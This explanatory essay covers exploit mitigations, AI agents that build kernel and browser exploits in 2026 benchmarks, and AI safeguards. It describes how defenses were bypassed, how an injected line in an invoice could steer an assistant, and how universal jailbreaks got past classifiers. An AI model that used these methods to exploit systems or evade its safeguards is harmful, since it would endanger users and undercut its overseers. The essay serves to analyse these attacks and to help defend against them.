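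The gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its widespread use by several groups is shrinking, according to Google's latest count of zero-days. BornCity's 2019 conclusion that administrators could wait up to 30 days to install Microsoft's patches without much extra risk is therefore outdated.

### Ninety zero-days in 2025

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, meaning vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was public, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021, higher than in earlier years. These totals alone give no sign that zero-day attacks are disappearing.

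The targets of zero-day attacks have changed much more than the total number of zero-days. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 zero-days, well down from 2021 and 2022. Zero-days in desktop and mobile operating systems rose from 31 to 39 in a year. Those in business products reached a new high of 43, or 48% of the total, and about half of these were in security and networking devices such as firewalls.

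Charrier and colleagues see the browser figures as a sign that hardening works, but add that attackers have become better at avoiding detection. Attacks on network devices are also hard to detect, because most of these devices cannot run the monitoring software that companies put on their computers. The count of 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of a network is therefore probably too low, and the move away from browsers may be larger than recorded.

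Memory errors caused roughly 35% of the 90 zero-days, while *CodeMechanic* attributes 25 of 31 zero-day exploits in the same year to memory corruption. The counts probably differ because they cover different products. Google's includes many business appliances, where command injection is common. In a command injection, a program builds a command from user-supplied text and runs it without checking the text for further commands. The program never accesses memory outside its objects, so canaries, ASLR, CFI and memory tagging don't stop the attack.

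One exploit for SonicWall remote-access appliances gave the attacker full control of the device without corrupting memory. It first obtained an administrator's session through a weakness in how the appliance created login tokens. It then sent the server a forged data object, which the server turned into running code without checking where the object came from. Finally, it used a zero-day in an internal service that ran files without verifying a signature.

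Mitigations may have pushed attackers toward such targets, and Charrier and colleagues expect this to continue as browsers and phones get harder to attack. But business appliances are also valuable targets because they sit at the entrance to a company's network and hold high privileges. The yearly counts don't distinguish between these two motives.

### More bugs per attack

The number of zero-days is a poor measure of the number of attacks, because one attack may need several zero-days. Suppose attackers carry out ten attacks in a year, using one zero-day in each. If a new mitigation then forces them to use three per attack, and they manage only five attacks the next year, the number of attacks halves but the number of zero-days rises from 10 to 15.

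Charrier and colleagues counted 17 zero-days in mobile operating systems in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. They attribute part of the 2025 rise to exploit chains with three or more vulnerabilities, and part to researchers recovering whole chains more often instead of single pieces. One chain against Android phones combined flaws in Chrome's page-rendering process, a graphics library and the graphics driver. Every browser sandbox escape found in 2025 went through a component of the operating system or the device's hardware, and none attacked the general design of the sandbox.

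These chains support Miller's description, in *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (2019), of a long-term shift from easily exploited stack overruns to "complex-and-expensive chains of multiple exploits". The 2016 slides compare two attacks on Internet Explorer. The one from 2003 is a plain stack overflow with injected code. The later one needs a corrupted array length to leak addresses, a search for gadgets, a corrupted pointer to a function table and a ROP chain, and its code still runs inside a sandbox.

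More steps usually mean more work, but hardly anyone has published what that work costs. The 2016 slides put the market value of an exploit at ten times that of a vulnerability, without giving a source. Microsoft's reward program at the time paid up to $15,000 for a report of a serious Edge browser flaw that included a working exploit, and up to $6,000 for a good report without one, a ratio of 2.5. Neither figure measures change over time. The same slides list the "unknown" cost to attackers as one of the problems with Microsoft's earlier approach to security.

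Apple says its memory tagging has made spyware chains much harder to rebuild, but this is also a company's judgment of its own product. Some evidence points the other way. Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days in 2025 to commercial surveillance companies than to traditional state espionage groups, the first time they had done so. These companies can spread the cost of an expensive exploit over many customers, so a higher development cost need not mean fewer victims.

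An attacker who wants less than full control of a device may need only one bug. Charrier and colleagues describe image files that exploited a flaw in Quram, a C++ library that Samsung phones use to read pictures. An unsandboxed Samsung system service uses this library to scan pictures on the phone, including any that arrive through WhatsApp. A single out-of-bounds write gave the attackers control of the service and therefore access to every photo and video on the phone.

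Android offered several defenses that could have made this harder. Samsung had compiled the library without pointer authentication or checks on where indirect jumps land, so jump-oriented programming could jump to any address. Android's hardened heap allocator, Scudo, did little to stop the attack, partly because Android leaves out a feature that delays the reuse of freed memory. ASLR was the only real obstacle, and the attackers bypassed it. Google has not confirmed that attackers used this particular flaw before the patch, but two confirmed zero-days from 2025 could be exploited under the same conditions.

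Ben Hawkes, who then led Project Zero, said in response to Miller's 2019 talk that browser exploit mitigations had stalled and that exploit development was ahead of them for now. According to PortSwigger, he found it significant that Microsoft now accepted that mitigations and sandboxes would not solve the problem by themselves. The later fall in browser zero-days suggests he was too pessimistic about browsers, though stronger sandboxes, which he recommended, may explain part of the fall.

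### Which defenses vendors adopted

A mitigation can only affect real attacks if vendors ship it, and they have mostly shipped the cheap ones. Szekeres and colleagues, who put the limit for wide adoption at roughly 10% overhead, listed what each defense cost and whether anyone used it in 2013. The figures come from the developers of each tool and from different tests, so they are rough estimates:

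| Defense | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In general use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable data pages | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| ASLR for libraries | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack in software | 5% | 12% | No |
| ASLR for the main program too, on 32-bit systems | 10% | 26% | No |
| The original CFI | 16% | 45% | No |
| SoftBound, complete bounds checking | 67% | 150% | No |

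Every defense in general use had an average overhead of about zero, so 10% is better understood as an upper limit than as a slowdown vendors readily accepted. A slowdown affects all of a program's users every day, but only those who are attacked benefit from the defense.

SoftBound shows why complete checking slows programs so much. For each pointer, it records in a separate table where the object begins and ends. When the program copies a pointer, it must also copy the record, and before each read or write through the pointer, it must look up the record and compare the address with both limits. In the earlier example of the 16-byte name, the record for the buffer would list bytes 0 to 15, and the program would stop before writing letter 17. SoftBound provably detects every spatial error but does not detect use after free. Adding a second system, CETS, to catch those errors more than doubles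 a program's running time.

Compatibility was also a barrier. SoftBound's records stay correct only if all of the program's code maintains them. If an older library changes a pointer without updating the table, the next check compares the new address with the old limits and may stop a correct program. An earlier defense, PointGuard, encrypted pointers in memory and decrypted them just before use. The *SoK* by Szekeres and colleagues attributes its failure mainly to incompatibility, since programmers had to change their source code and protected programs could not work with existing compiled libraries.

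Non-executable pages, ASLR and canaries need no changes to a program's source code, rarely break correct programs, and still help if some libraries lack them. This is partly because they check so little. They don't track objects or types, so they have no records to keep up to date, but they also can't distinguish a write to a buffer from a write to an administrator flag.

The defenses vendors have adopted since 2013 fit the same pattern. Control Flow Guard slows programs only slightly, and Intel's shadow stack and Apple's memory tagging do their checks in hardware. In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect new hardware features and looked only at software. Processor makers have since added several, which make checks faster but take years to reach most devices.

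### Writing new code in a safer language

Programs written in memory-safe languages do not need mitigations for the errors those languages prevent. Rust, which Google chose for much of Android's low-level code, enforces most of its rules at compile time. Its compiler tracks which part of the program owns each object and rejects code that could use an object after freeing it. Where the compiler cannot prove that an index is within bounds, it adds a run-time check. Most languages with similar guarantees, such as C#, use a garbage collector to free unused memory while the program runs, which is a problem for an operating system's kernel. Miller's 2020 slides describe C# as a wonderful language that does not suit many systems programs.

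Google aimed to move new Android code to safe languages over time instead of rewriting the system (Google, 2022). It reported that about 21% of new low-level code in Android 13 was in Rust. Android then contained about 1.5 million lines of Rust, in which nobody had yet found a memory-safety vulnerability.

Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that writing new code in memory-safe languages reduces memory errors faster than expected, even though the old C and C++ code is still there. People keep finding and fixing the bugs in old code, so recent code contains a large share of those that remain, and the total falls quickly once new code stops adding them.

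Android's data are consistent with this. Its memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over the same period. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025, and that Android's Rust code has about one thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++ code.

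The thousandfold difference is probably imprecise, because there are so few Rust bugs that one or two more would change the ratio a lot, and researchers have had less time to examine the Rust code. The developers may also have written less new code in recent years, or other defenses may have helped. Even so, a fall of more than three quarters in five years is very different from Microsoft's 70%, which had hardly moved in fourteen years.

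Rust also seems to be less work for Google's developers than the C++ it replaces. They had to withdraw Rust changes a quarter as often and spent 25% less time reviewing them. These differences could reflect which teams and projects chose Rust first. A mitigation, by contrast, adds overhead every time the program runs.

These figures count bugs and are only weak evidence about attacks. Charrier and colleagues describe an Android zero-day from 2025 that exploited a use after free in the Android Runtime, the component that runs apps. The flaw in Samsung's image library was in C++ code that Samsung had added. An attacker needs only one suitable bug, so a large drop in bugs may lead to a much smaller drop in successful attacks.

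### Unsafe code inside safe languages

Rust programs sometimes need to do things the compiler cannot check, such as accessing hardware directly. A programmer can mark a section of code as "unsafe", which allows a few extra operations, including access to memory through an unchecked pointer. The programmer is then responsible for making sure that the section follows the rules. Other code can call it through an ordinary function and rely on the programmer having done so.

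Rust's promise of memory safety matters most in its own libraries, which almost every Rust program uses. In November 2026, Bae reported in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* that Microsoft researchers had found memory-safety bugs in two of them, core and std. A program with no unsafe code of its own could trigger some of these bugs and corrupt memory while obeying every rule the compiler enforces. Bae traces the bugs to three patterns of misplaced trust in unsafe code.

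This weakens the guarantee, but Rust is still safer than C. Its unsafe sections are marked, so reviewers know where to look, whereas in C any line that uses a pointer could contain the error. A fix in the standard library also protects every program rebuilt with the new version. A bug in a library does not necessarily lead to a working exploit for the programs that use it.

Google found a memory-safety flaw in the unsafe code of a Rust program that reads AVIF images on Android. According to BetterWorld Technology, the Scudo allocator kept the flaw from being exploitable, and there is no sign that attackers used it. Scudo failed to protect Samsung's C++ library, and the outcomes may have differed because the two bugs gave an attacker different amounts of control.

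Google's Go language has an equivalent way around its safety checks, a package called unsafe. Ollama, a program for running AI language models on one's own computer, is written largely in Go and used this package when it converted model files. According to The Hacker News, the resulting leak, which the researchers who found it named Bleeding Llama, probably affected more than 300,000 servers.

A model file states the size of each block of its data, and Ollama did not check that size, even though an attacker could supply the file. If the stated size was larger than the data in the file, Ollama read past the end of its heap buffer and included whatever was there in the model. The attacker could then have the server upload the finished model to their own machine and read the leaked memory from it. That memory could include passwords for other services and other users' conversations. The attacker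 did not need to log in or use a second bug.

Go checks the bounds of ordinary arrays, so the same mistake in normal Go code would have stopped the operation with an error, but the programmers had turned the check off here. ASLR and CFI would not have helped, because the attack did not rely on knowing a memory address or redirect the program's control flow.

Around the same time, the security firm Striga published two further flaws in Ollama, both in its updater for Windows. The updater did not verify that an update was genuine, and it let the update server choose where to store the file. An attacker who controlled the server's responses could therefore place a program in the folder whose contents Windows runs at every login. Neither flaw is a memory error, so a memory-safe language would not have prevented them.

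### Pointers that carry their own limits

Old C and C++ code will remain in use for a long time, and software bounds checking has been too slow for it. CHERI, a research project of the University of Cambridge and SRI International, moves the checking into the processor. It replaces each pointer with a capability, which contains the address, the limits of the memory it may reach, and its permitted uses, such as reading or writing. The processor checks every access against these limits.

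Each capability has an extra bit that marks it as genuine, and programs cannot write this bit directly. Instructions can move a capability's address or narrow its limits, but cannot widen them. If a program overwrites any part of a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the bit, and the next attempt to use the capability fails.

For the 16-byte name, the program would receive a capability for bytes 0 to 15. Writing a seventeenth letter would cause a fault. Memory tagging would also catch this overflow, unless the two tags happened to match. The overflow could not produce a working return address, because the bytes of a name are not a genuine capability. An attacker who leaked every address in the program still could not turn a number into a pointer, so CHERI, unlike ASLR, canaries, signed pointers and random tags, does not depend on a secret. Miller's 2020 slides describe CHERI's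 capabilities as unforgeable and as allowing fine-grained control of memory access.

A capability's limits stay valid after the program frees the object, so to protect against dangling pointers, the system has to search memory for old capabilities and cancel them before it reuses the space. A bug that reads leftover data inside its own buffer, like the leak in Calif's exploit, passes the bounds check unless the program clears the buffer first. The limits cover a whole object by default, so an overflow from a buffer into an administrator flag in the same record succeeds unless the compiler sets narrower limits for each field.

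CHERI is harder to adopt than the mitigations vendors have chosen so far. Its pointers, called capabilities, take 128 bits on a 64-bit machine, twice the usual size, so programs use more memory and cache. Developers must recompile their programs and correct code that stores pointers as plain numbers, and users need new processors. Arm has built a prototype called Morello, but the phones and PCs most people use do not have capability hardware.

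## What changes when AI models develop the exploits?

Most C and C++ programs still depend on the older mitigations, and much of their protection comes from making attacks slow and dependent on rare skill. An exploit writer has to search for gadgets, arrange the heap, often find another bug that leaks an address, and redo much of this for the next version of the software. In 1998, Solar Designer defended his non-executable stack partly because attacks on it took longer to adapt to a particular system, an advantage that depends on a person having to do the adapting.

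In 2026, several groups assigned exploit development to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, read the results and decide what to try next without waiting for a person.

### Anthropic's assessment of April 2026

Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview before giving a limited group of companies access to it. As Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe, they put the model in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, asked it to find a vulnerability, and let it work. (Nicholas Carlini also led the 2015 study of ideal CFI.) They write that the exploits they discuss attacked fully hardened systems. But a system can have all its defenses switched on without any of them covering the vulnerable code, and the defenses that mattered differed between cases:

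| Target | Defenses in the way | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD's file server, over the network | No canary in the vulnerable function and no kernel ASLR | Full control, with no human help after the first request |
| Linux kernel, over the network | The kernel's standard defenses | Bugs found, but no working exploit |
| Linux kernel, from an ordinary account | The standard defenses, including kernel ASLR | Nearly a dozen exploits, each chaining two to four bugs |
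| Major web browsers | ASLR, compiler hardening and sandboxes | Memory exploits by the model alone, which people then helped it extend beyond the sandbox |

The FreeBSD result is weak evidence about mitigations because the exploit didn't have to bypass stack canaries or address randomization. FreeBSD's compiler setting adds canaries only to functions with an array of characters, and the buffer in this function held integers. A similar rule had left Windows' animated-cursor code without a canary. The FreeBSD kernel also loads at the same address every time, so the model could look up its gadgets without leaking an address. The model still had to build a ROP chain of 20 gadgets, which was too long for the overflow, so it split the chain across six requests.

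The Linux results are a better test. The model found many memory errors that could be reached over the network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered defenses. Starting from an ordinary account, the model succeeded by combining bugs. In one case it used the first bug to defeat kernel ASLR, another to read an important record, and a third to write to a freed object.

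The researchers also gave the model 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half. In one published example, the bug let a program read kernel memory one byte at a time. A Linux check that stops the kernel from copying most heap objects to ordinary programs blocked the obvious targets. The model identified the kinds of memory the check permits and found everything it needed there. The check enforced its rule correctly, as CFI does when an attacker uses only permitted targets. This exploit took under a day and cost less than $2,000, and another cost less than $1,000. Both need a network administration permission that most hardened machines deny to ordinary users.

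In the most quoted comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, turned known bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and gained control of a processor register in 29 more attempts. According to a footnote, the target was a test program that imitates the Firefox process for web pages, without the browser's sandbox or its other layered defenses. The experiment shows a large gain in skill at writing exploits, but it doesn't measure how often either model could take over a real user's browser.

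A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets anyone crash the machine. The run that found it cost under $50, but that figure understates the cost of the search because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers who use AI models may get much less trouble from defenses that work mainly by making an attack tedious. They contrast such friction with "hard barriers", name kernel ASLR and W^X as examples of the latter, and recommend keeping them.

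Kernel ASLR is a strange example of a "hard" barrier, because the model's own exploits got past it. The model found, for instance, that the kernel deliberately reveals an address to ordinary programs. W^X did not stop the FreeBSD attack either, because the attack used ROP. "Hard" therefore can't mean that a capable attacker is unable to get through. A more defensible reading is that an attacker needs an address to defeat kernel ASLR, and more work on the first bug often can't supply one, so it usually has to come from another bug, whereas arranging the heap or searching for gadgets only takes patience.

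On this reading, a barrier that takes extra bugs to bypass stops attackers only while suitable bugs are scarce. If a model can find those bugs easily, part of the barrier only slows attackers down.

Models help least with defenses that limit an attacker's attempts on the victim's own machine. A wrong guess at a random memory tag crashes the program no matter how many copies of a model worked on the exploit. But a model can spend more time beforehand making the exploit rely less on luck. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic post, describes a Chrome bug for which the public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that almost always works. Seunghyun Lee, an expert, had discussed the plan the model used with the author of an earlier exploit, and said they had quickly dismissed it as too complex.

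### The same bugs with defenses on and off

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison. The researchers collected 898 known bugs and gave agents an input that triggers each one. An agent succeeded if, within two hours, it used that bug to run code with privileges it should not have. They first switched off several standard defenses, then repeated the solved tasks with the defenses on. Academics designed the benchmark, but Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the co-authors.

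The defenses were canaries and ASLR for ordinary programs, and kernel ASLR and limits on unprivileged access to kernel features for Linux. For V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, they were ASLR and a "heap sandbox", which tries to confine the damage from a corrupted object to one region of memory. Each cell gives the number of successes without and then with these defenses:

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
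|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

The defenses stopped 94% of GPT-5.4's exploits, 82% of GPT-5.5's and 71% of Mythos Preview's, so they were least effective against the strongest model. The surviving exploits mostly used known techniques. Against ASLR, for example, agents overwrote only part of a pointer or guessed a few bits of an address.

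These percentages probably overstate what the defenses contributed. Each model had one attempt per task, and a second attempt without defenses would also have failed on some tasks the model solved the first time. More time would also have helped the models, since Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after six hours in a longer run without defenses. However, the switchable defenses did not include CFI, shadow stacks or memory tagging, so the percentages may understate what a fuller set of defenses would contribute.

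*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave agents 41 known V8 bugs along with their fixes, and kept every defense that V8 ships with turned on. Mythos Preview managed to run its own code using 18 of the bugs. Of eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one bug. The public models could usually trigger a bug, and some gained control of memory inside the heap sandbox, but they rarely escaped it. In late May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months.

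### A public model against Android

By November, a model that anyone could pay to use was exploiting kernels with production defenses. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) started from 10,301 published Linux kernel flaws and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to look for those that an ordinary Android app could exploit. The agent had no web search, so it could not copy existing exploits. It triggered 38 of the flaws from an app and turned 17 of these into exploits that took full control of a virtual phone. Kernel ASLR, CFI and Android's usual restrictions on apps were active, and a separate program checked each exploit on a fresh copy of the phone.

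A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of the agent's time and $321. Including failed attempts and screening, each success cost $1,692. The size of the drop in cost is unknown without comparable figures from earlier years.

The cost of adapting an exploit to another system bears directly on Solar Designer's argument. The agent adapted all 17 exploits to a newer version of the same kernel branch, at a median cost of about $12, and to a neighboring branch for about $33. It also adapted nine of them to real Pixel phones, succeeding in 12 of 14 trials. Once attackers have one working exploit, diversity between systems adds only a small cost.

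Of the 21 failures, 16 hit the spending limit of $1,250 per bug. In many of these, the agent had built parts of an exploit that worked only with debugging aids, which a real attacker would not have. Some of them might have succeeded with a bigger budget. In the other five, the agent concluded that the bug could not give it control, for example because the overflow reached only unused padding.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), OpenAI reported a larger run with an unreleased model. In October, agents audited the latest Linux kernel and produced exploits for 948 distinct flaws, at $1,279 each, with a desktop distribution's standard protections on. OpenAI examined 166 of the exploits and found ten techniques that outside specialists had not seen before. These counts are OpenAI's own, and in an earlier run 20 of 200 claimed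 successes had used a different bug from the assigned one. Those 20 exploits still worked, so the error matters more for measuring the model than for judging the danger.

### Where models failed or needed experts

In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues found a Linux bug in which the kernel frees the same block of memory twice. A hardening check detects this and kills the program before an attacker can exploit it. Their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, tried to get around the check for two days and failed. A human expert then saw that an unrelated networking feature could delay the second free, and the agent finished most of the remaining work. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that exploiting complex bugs on a hardened kernel still requires human expertise at critical steps.

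That conclusion is already weaker for newer models, since GPT-5.6 Sol had no such guidance in the Android study. But people had published exploits for ten of the 38 Android bugs, and the agent exploited only seven of those ten within its budget.

Chrome offers the best evidence that hardening still matters. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, the model built attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 in computing. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer. According to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the same researchers spent around $100,000 on a similar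 attack against Chrome and failed.

The security company XBOW used GPT-5.6 Sol to chain three new bugs into an exploit that ran code on Windows from a Chrome page, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). It took six days and, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Inteligenţa artificială a creat în doar şase zile un exploit pentru Chrome*, about $40,000 in model costs. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, checked the results and worked out which bugs to combine. As with Calif's exploit for Apple's memory tagging, the model made a few experts much faster.

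Bruce Schneier and David Lie also criticize Anthropic's claims in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They call the April examples a "highlight reel" and point out that nobody outside the company knows how often the model raises false alarms. This is a fair complaint about bug reports, but less so about exploits, because running an exploit shows whether it works. They add that the security company Aisle reproduced many of the examples with smaller public models. If so, Mythos Preview is less exceptional than Anthropic suggests, and more attackers already have similar tools.

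The UK's AI Security Institute also judged that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Such limits may not last long. In April, Mythos Preview failed to exploit the Linux kernel over the network. On 27 October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) listed five attack chains from a newer, unreleased model, including a remote attack on Linux that needs no action by the user.

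### Fixing the bugs first

Developers can use the same models before attackers do. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that, by Chrome 156, Google had fixed 62 Chrome flaws found by Anthropic's newer model, including 13 that allow sandbox escapes. Bajaj and colleagues used a one-line change to fix their Linux bug, which more than four years of automated testing and review had missed. Writing an exploit also helps developers decide what to fix first. If the model had not exploited the FreeBSD overflow, Carlini and colleagues might have assumed that a canary protected it and dismissed it as unexploitable.

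Fixing bugs makes the remaining mitigations stronger. Suppose an exploit chain needs three different bugs, and an attacker has an 80% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If developers' fixes halve the chance for each bug, the chance of finding all three falls to about 6%. For an attack that needs only one bug, the same fixes would reduce the chance from 80% to 40%. The numbers are invented, and the searches are unlikely to be independent, but the example illustrates why it is still useful to make attackers combine bugs, even if each bug is easy to exploit.

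Getting fixes to users is harder. When Anthropic published its assessment in April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, partly because people checked the reports before sending them. Ten days into OpenAI's project, Linux developers had patched 61 of the privilege escalation bugs, and patches for 43 more were waiting.

A published fix also shows attackers where the bug is. Shehada and Qian tracked fixes for the Android flaws their agent had exploited. In the eight cases where a fix reached a Pixel 9 or Pixel 10 during the study, it took a median of 181 days. Only three of the 17 exploited flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins. A mitigation that adds a week to an attacker's work would be valuable if updates arrived within days, but it makes little difference when they take six months.

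## Do AI safeguards against a whole category of harm face the same problem?

Companies that offer language models try to stop people from using them for certain harms, such as making chemical or biological weapons or breaking into computers. A category-wide safeguard aims to block one whole kind of harm, however someone attempts it, and in this respect it resembles a generic mitigation. Attackers have bypassed every widely used mitigation, which is a reason to expect the same of AI safeguards.

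### Refusals, classifiers and fixed plans

The most common safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals so that the model itself declines similar requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker doesn't have to find a new jailbreak for each request.

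A developer can also add classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that check the main model's inputs and outputs and stop the exchange if it looks harmful.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses a different problem called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a model processes. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to read a plumber's invoice, pay it if it is under $200, and otherwise ask first. Somebody has added a line to the invoice telling the assistant to forward the user's email. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the design, CaMeL splits the work:

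1. A "privileged" model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no access to tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount.
3. An interpreter runs the plan. It records where each value came from and checks a policy before each action, for example that payments go only to accounts the user has saved.

The hidden line has no effect because the plan contains no step that forwards email, and the model that read the line cannot send anything.

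### The argument from software

The software record suggests an argument with three premises:

- The defense blocks a mechanism or a proxy, not the harm itself. Non-executable memory blocks injected code, but the attacker wants control of the machine, and injected code is only one way to get it.
- The attacker moves after the defender has fixed the defense. Solar Designer's non-executable stack was public when he and others worked out how to return into the library instead.
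- What the defense still permits is enough to cause the harm. The code already in a program can do anything that injected code could.

If all three premises hold for a safeguard, it will slow a capable attacker but not stop them. But any of the premises can fail, even in software. Memory-safe languages prevent the memory error itself rather than one way of exploiting it. Carlini and colleagues found no way for an attacker in an nginx worker to start a shell under ideal CFI with a shadow stack, because no execution path the policy permitted would start one.

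### How close the check is to the harm

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that resemble its training examples, but resemblance is only a proxy for harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a model on successful attacks so that it would refuse them in future, but the refusals did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to computer code. In an automated test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone blocked only 14% of attacks. The researchers had kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary harmful requests.

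Sharma and colleagues, at Anthropic, built classifiers that check content more directly. They start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of rules for what to block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes thousands of example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers translate, paraphrase and disguise them to add variety. They train one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs. The output classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

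An output classifier depends less on the attacker's technique than non-executable memory does. If a new trick makes the model write the same dangerous instructions, the classifier can still recognize them. In this respect it is closer to the harm than any mitigation except memory safety. But it checks text, and the meaning of text can depend on context. Later testing at Anthropic found attackers who made the model disguise its answers so that they looked harmless without the question.

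CaMeL restricts where instructions can come from and does not judge whether text is harmful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents that call one another, describes the guarantee as a form of control-flow integrity. The user's request fixes every path through the plan, and untrusted data cannot add a new one. CaMeL offers no protection against a malicious user because it trusts the user's request.

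### No exact line around harm

W^X is an exact rule, so the processor can check it without error. "Harmful" has no exact definition, so a classifier has to estimate whether an answer is harmful, and its developer has to choose how high that estimate must be to block the answer. A stricter setting blocks more attacks but also more legitimate users. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues first tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

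Harmful requests are especially hard to separate from legitimate ones in computer security. *GPT-5.6*, a post by thezvi, argues that defensive work and attacks involve much of the same work. It describes the bypass of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as, in effect, asking the model to fix some code. Harmful requests are easier to separate out when they concern biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that categories with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend without losing valuable ones.

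Developers have responded by writing down where they draw the line. Anthropic published a list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating for jailbreaks modeled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it gives a score from zero to three for each of four things:

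- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do
- how many kinds of attack it covers
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to find

The draft is open for comment until December 21, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. It scores capability gain relative to existing tools, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to them gets a zero. The same jailbreak could score high in 2026 and zero in 2028, after other tools have caught up. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure harm, but it means that a classifier's developer has to keep revising what to block, which nobody has to do for W^X.

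### What attackers achieved against classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested their prototype by inviting 405 people to break it, of whom about 183 were active. They told participants how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours by the researchers' estimate and submitted 113 reports, but no report answered all ten questions. When the researchers required full detail, the best report answered five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

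This is a better test than the early tests of canaries and CFI, and closer to Apple's tests of its memory tagging, because the attackers knew the design. One reported attack seemed to succeed at first, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it. Implementation mistakes similarly reduced the number of random bits in ASLR.

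The prototype refused too many requests to be usable as a product. An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of the automated attacks, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. The participants in the reward program did not attack this version.

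In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An earlier trial had found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, which is weak evidence that none is within reach, because this trial found one in a similar number of hours.

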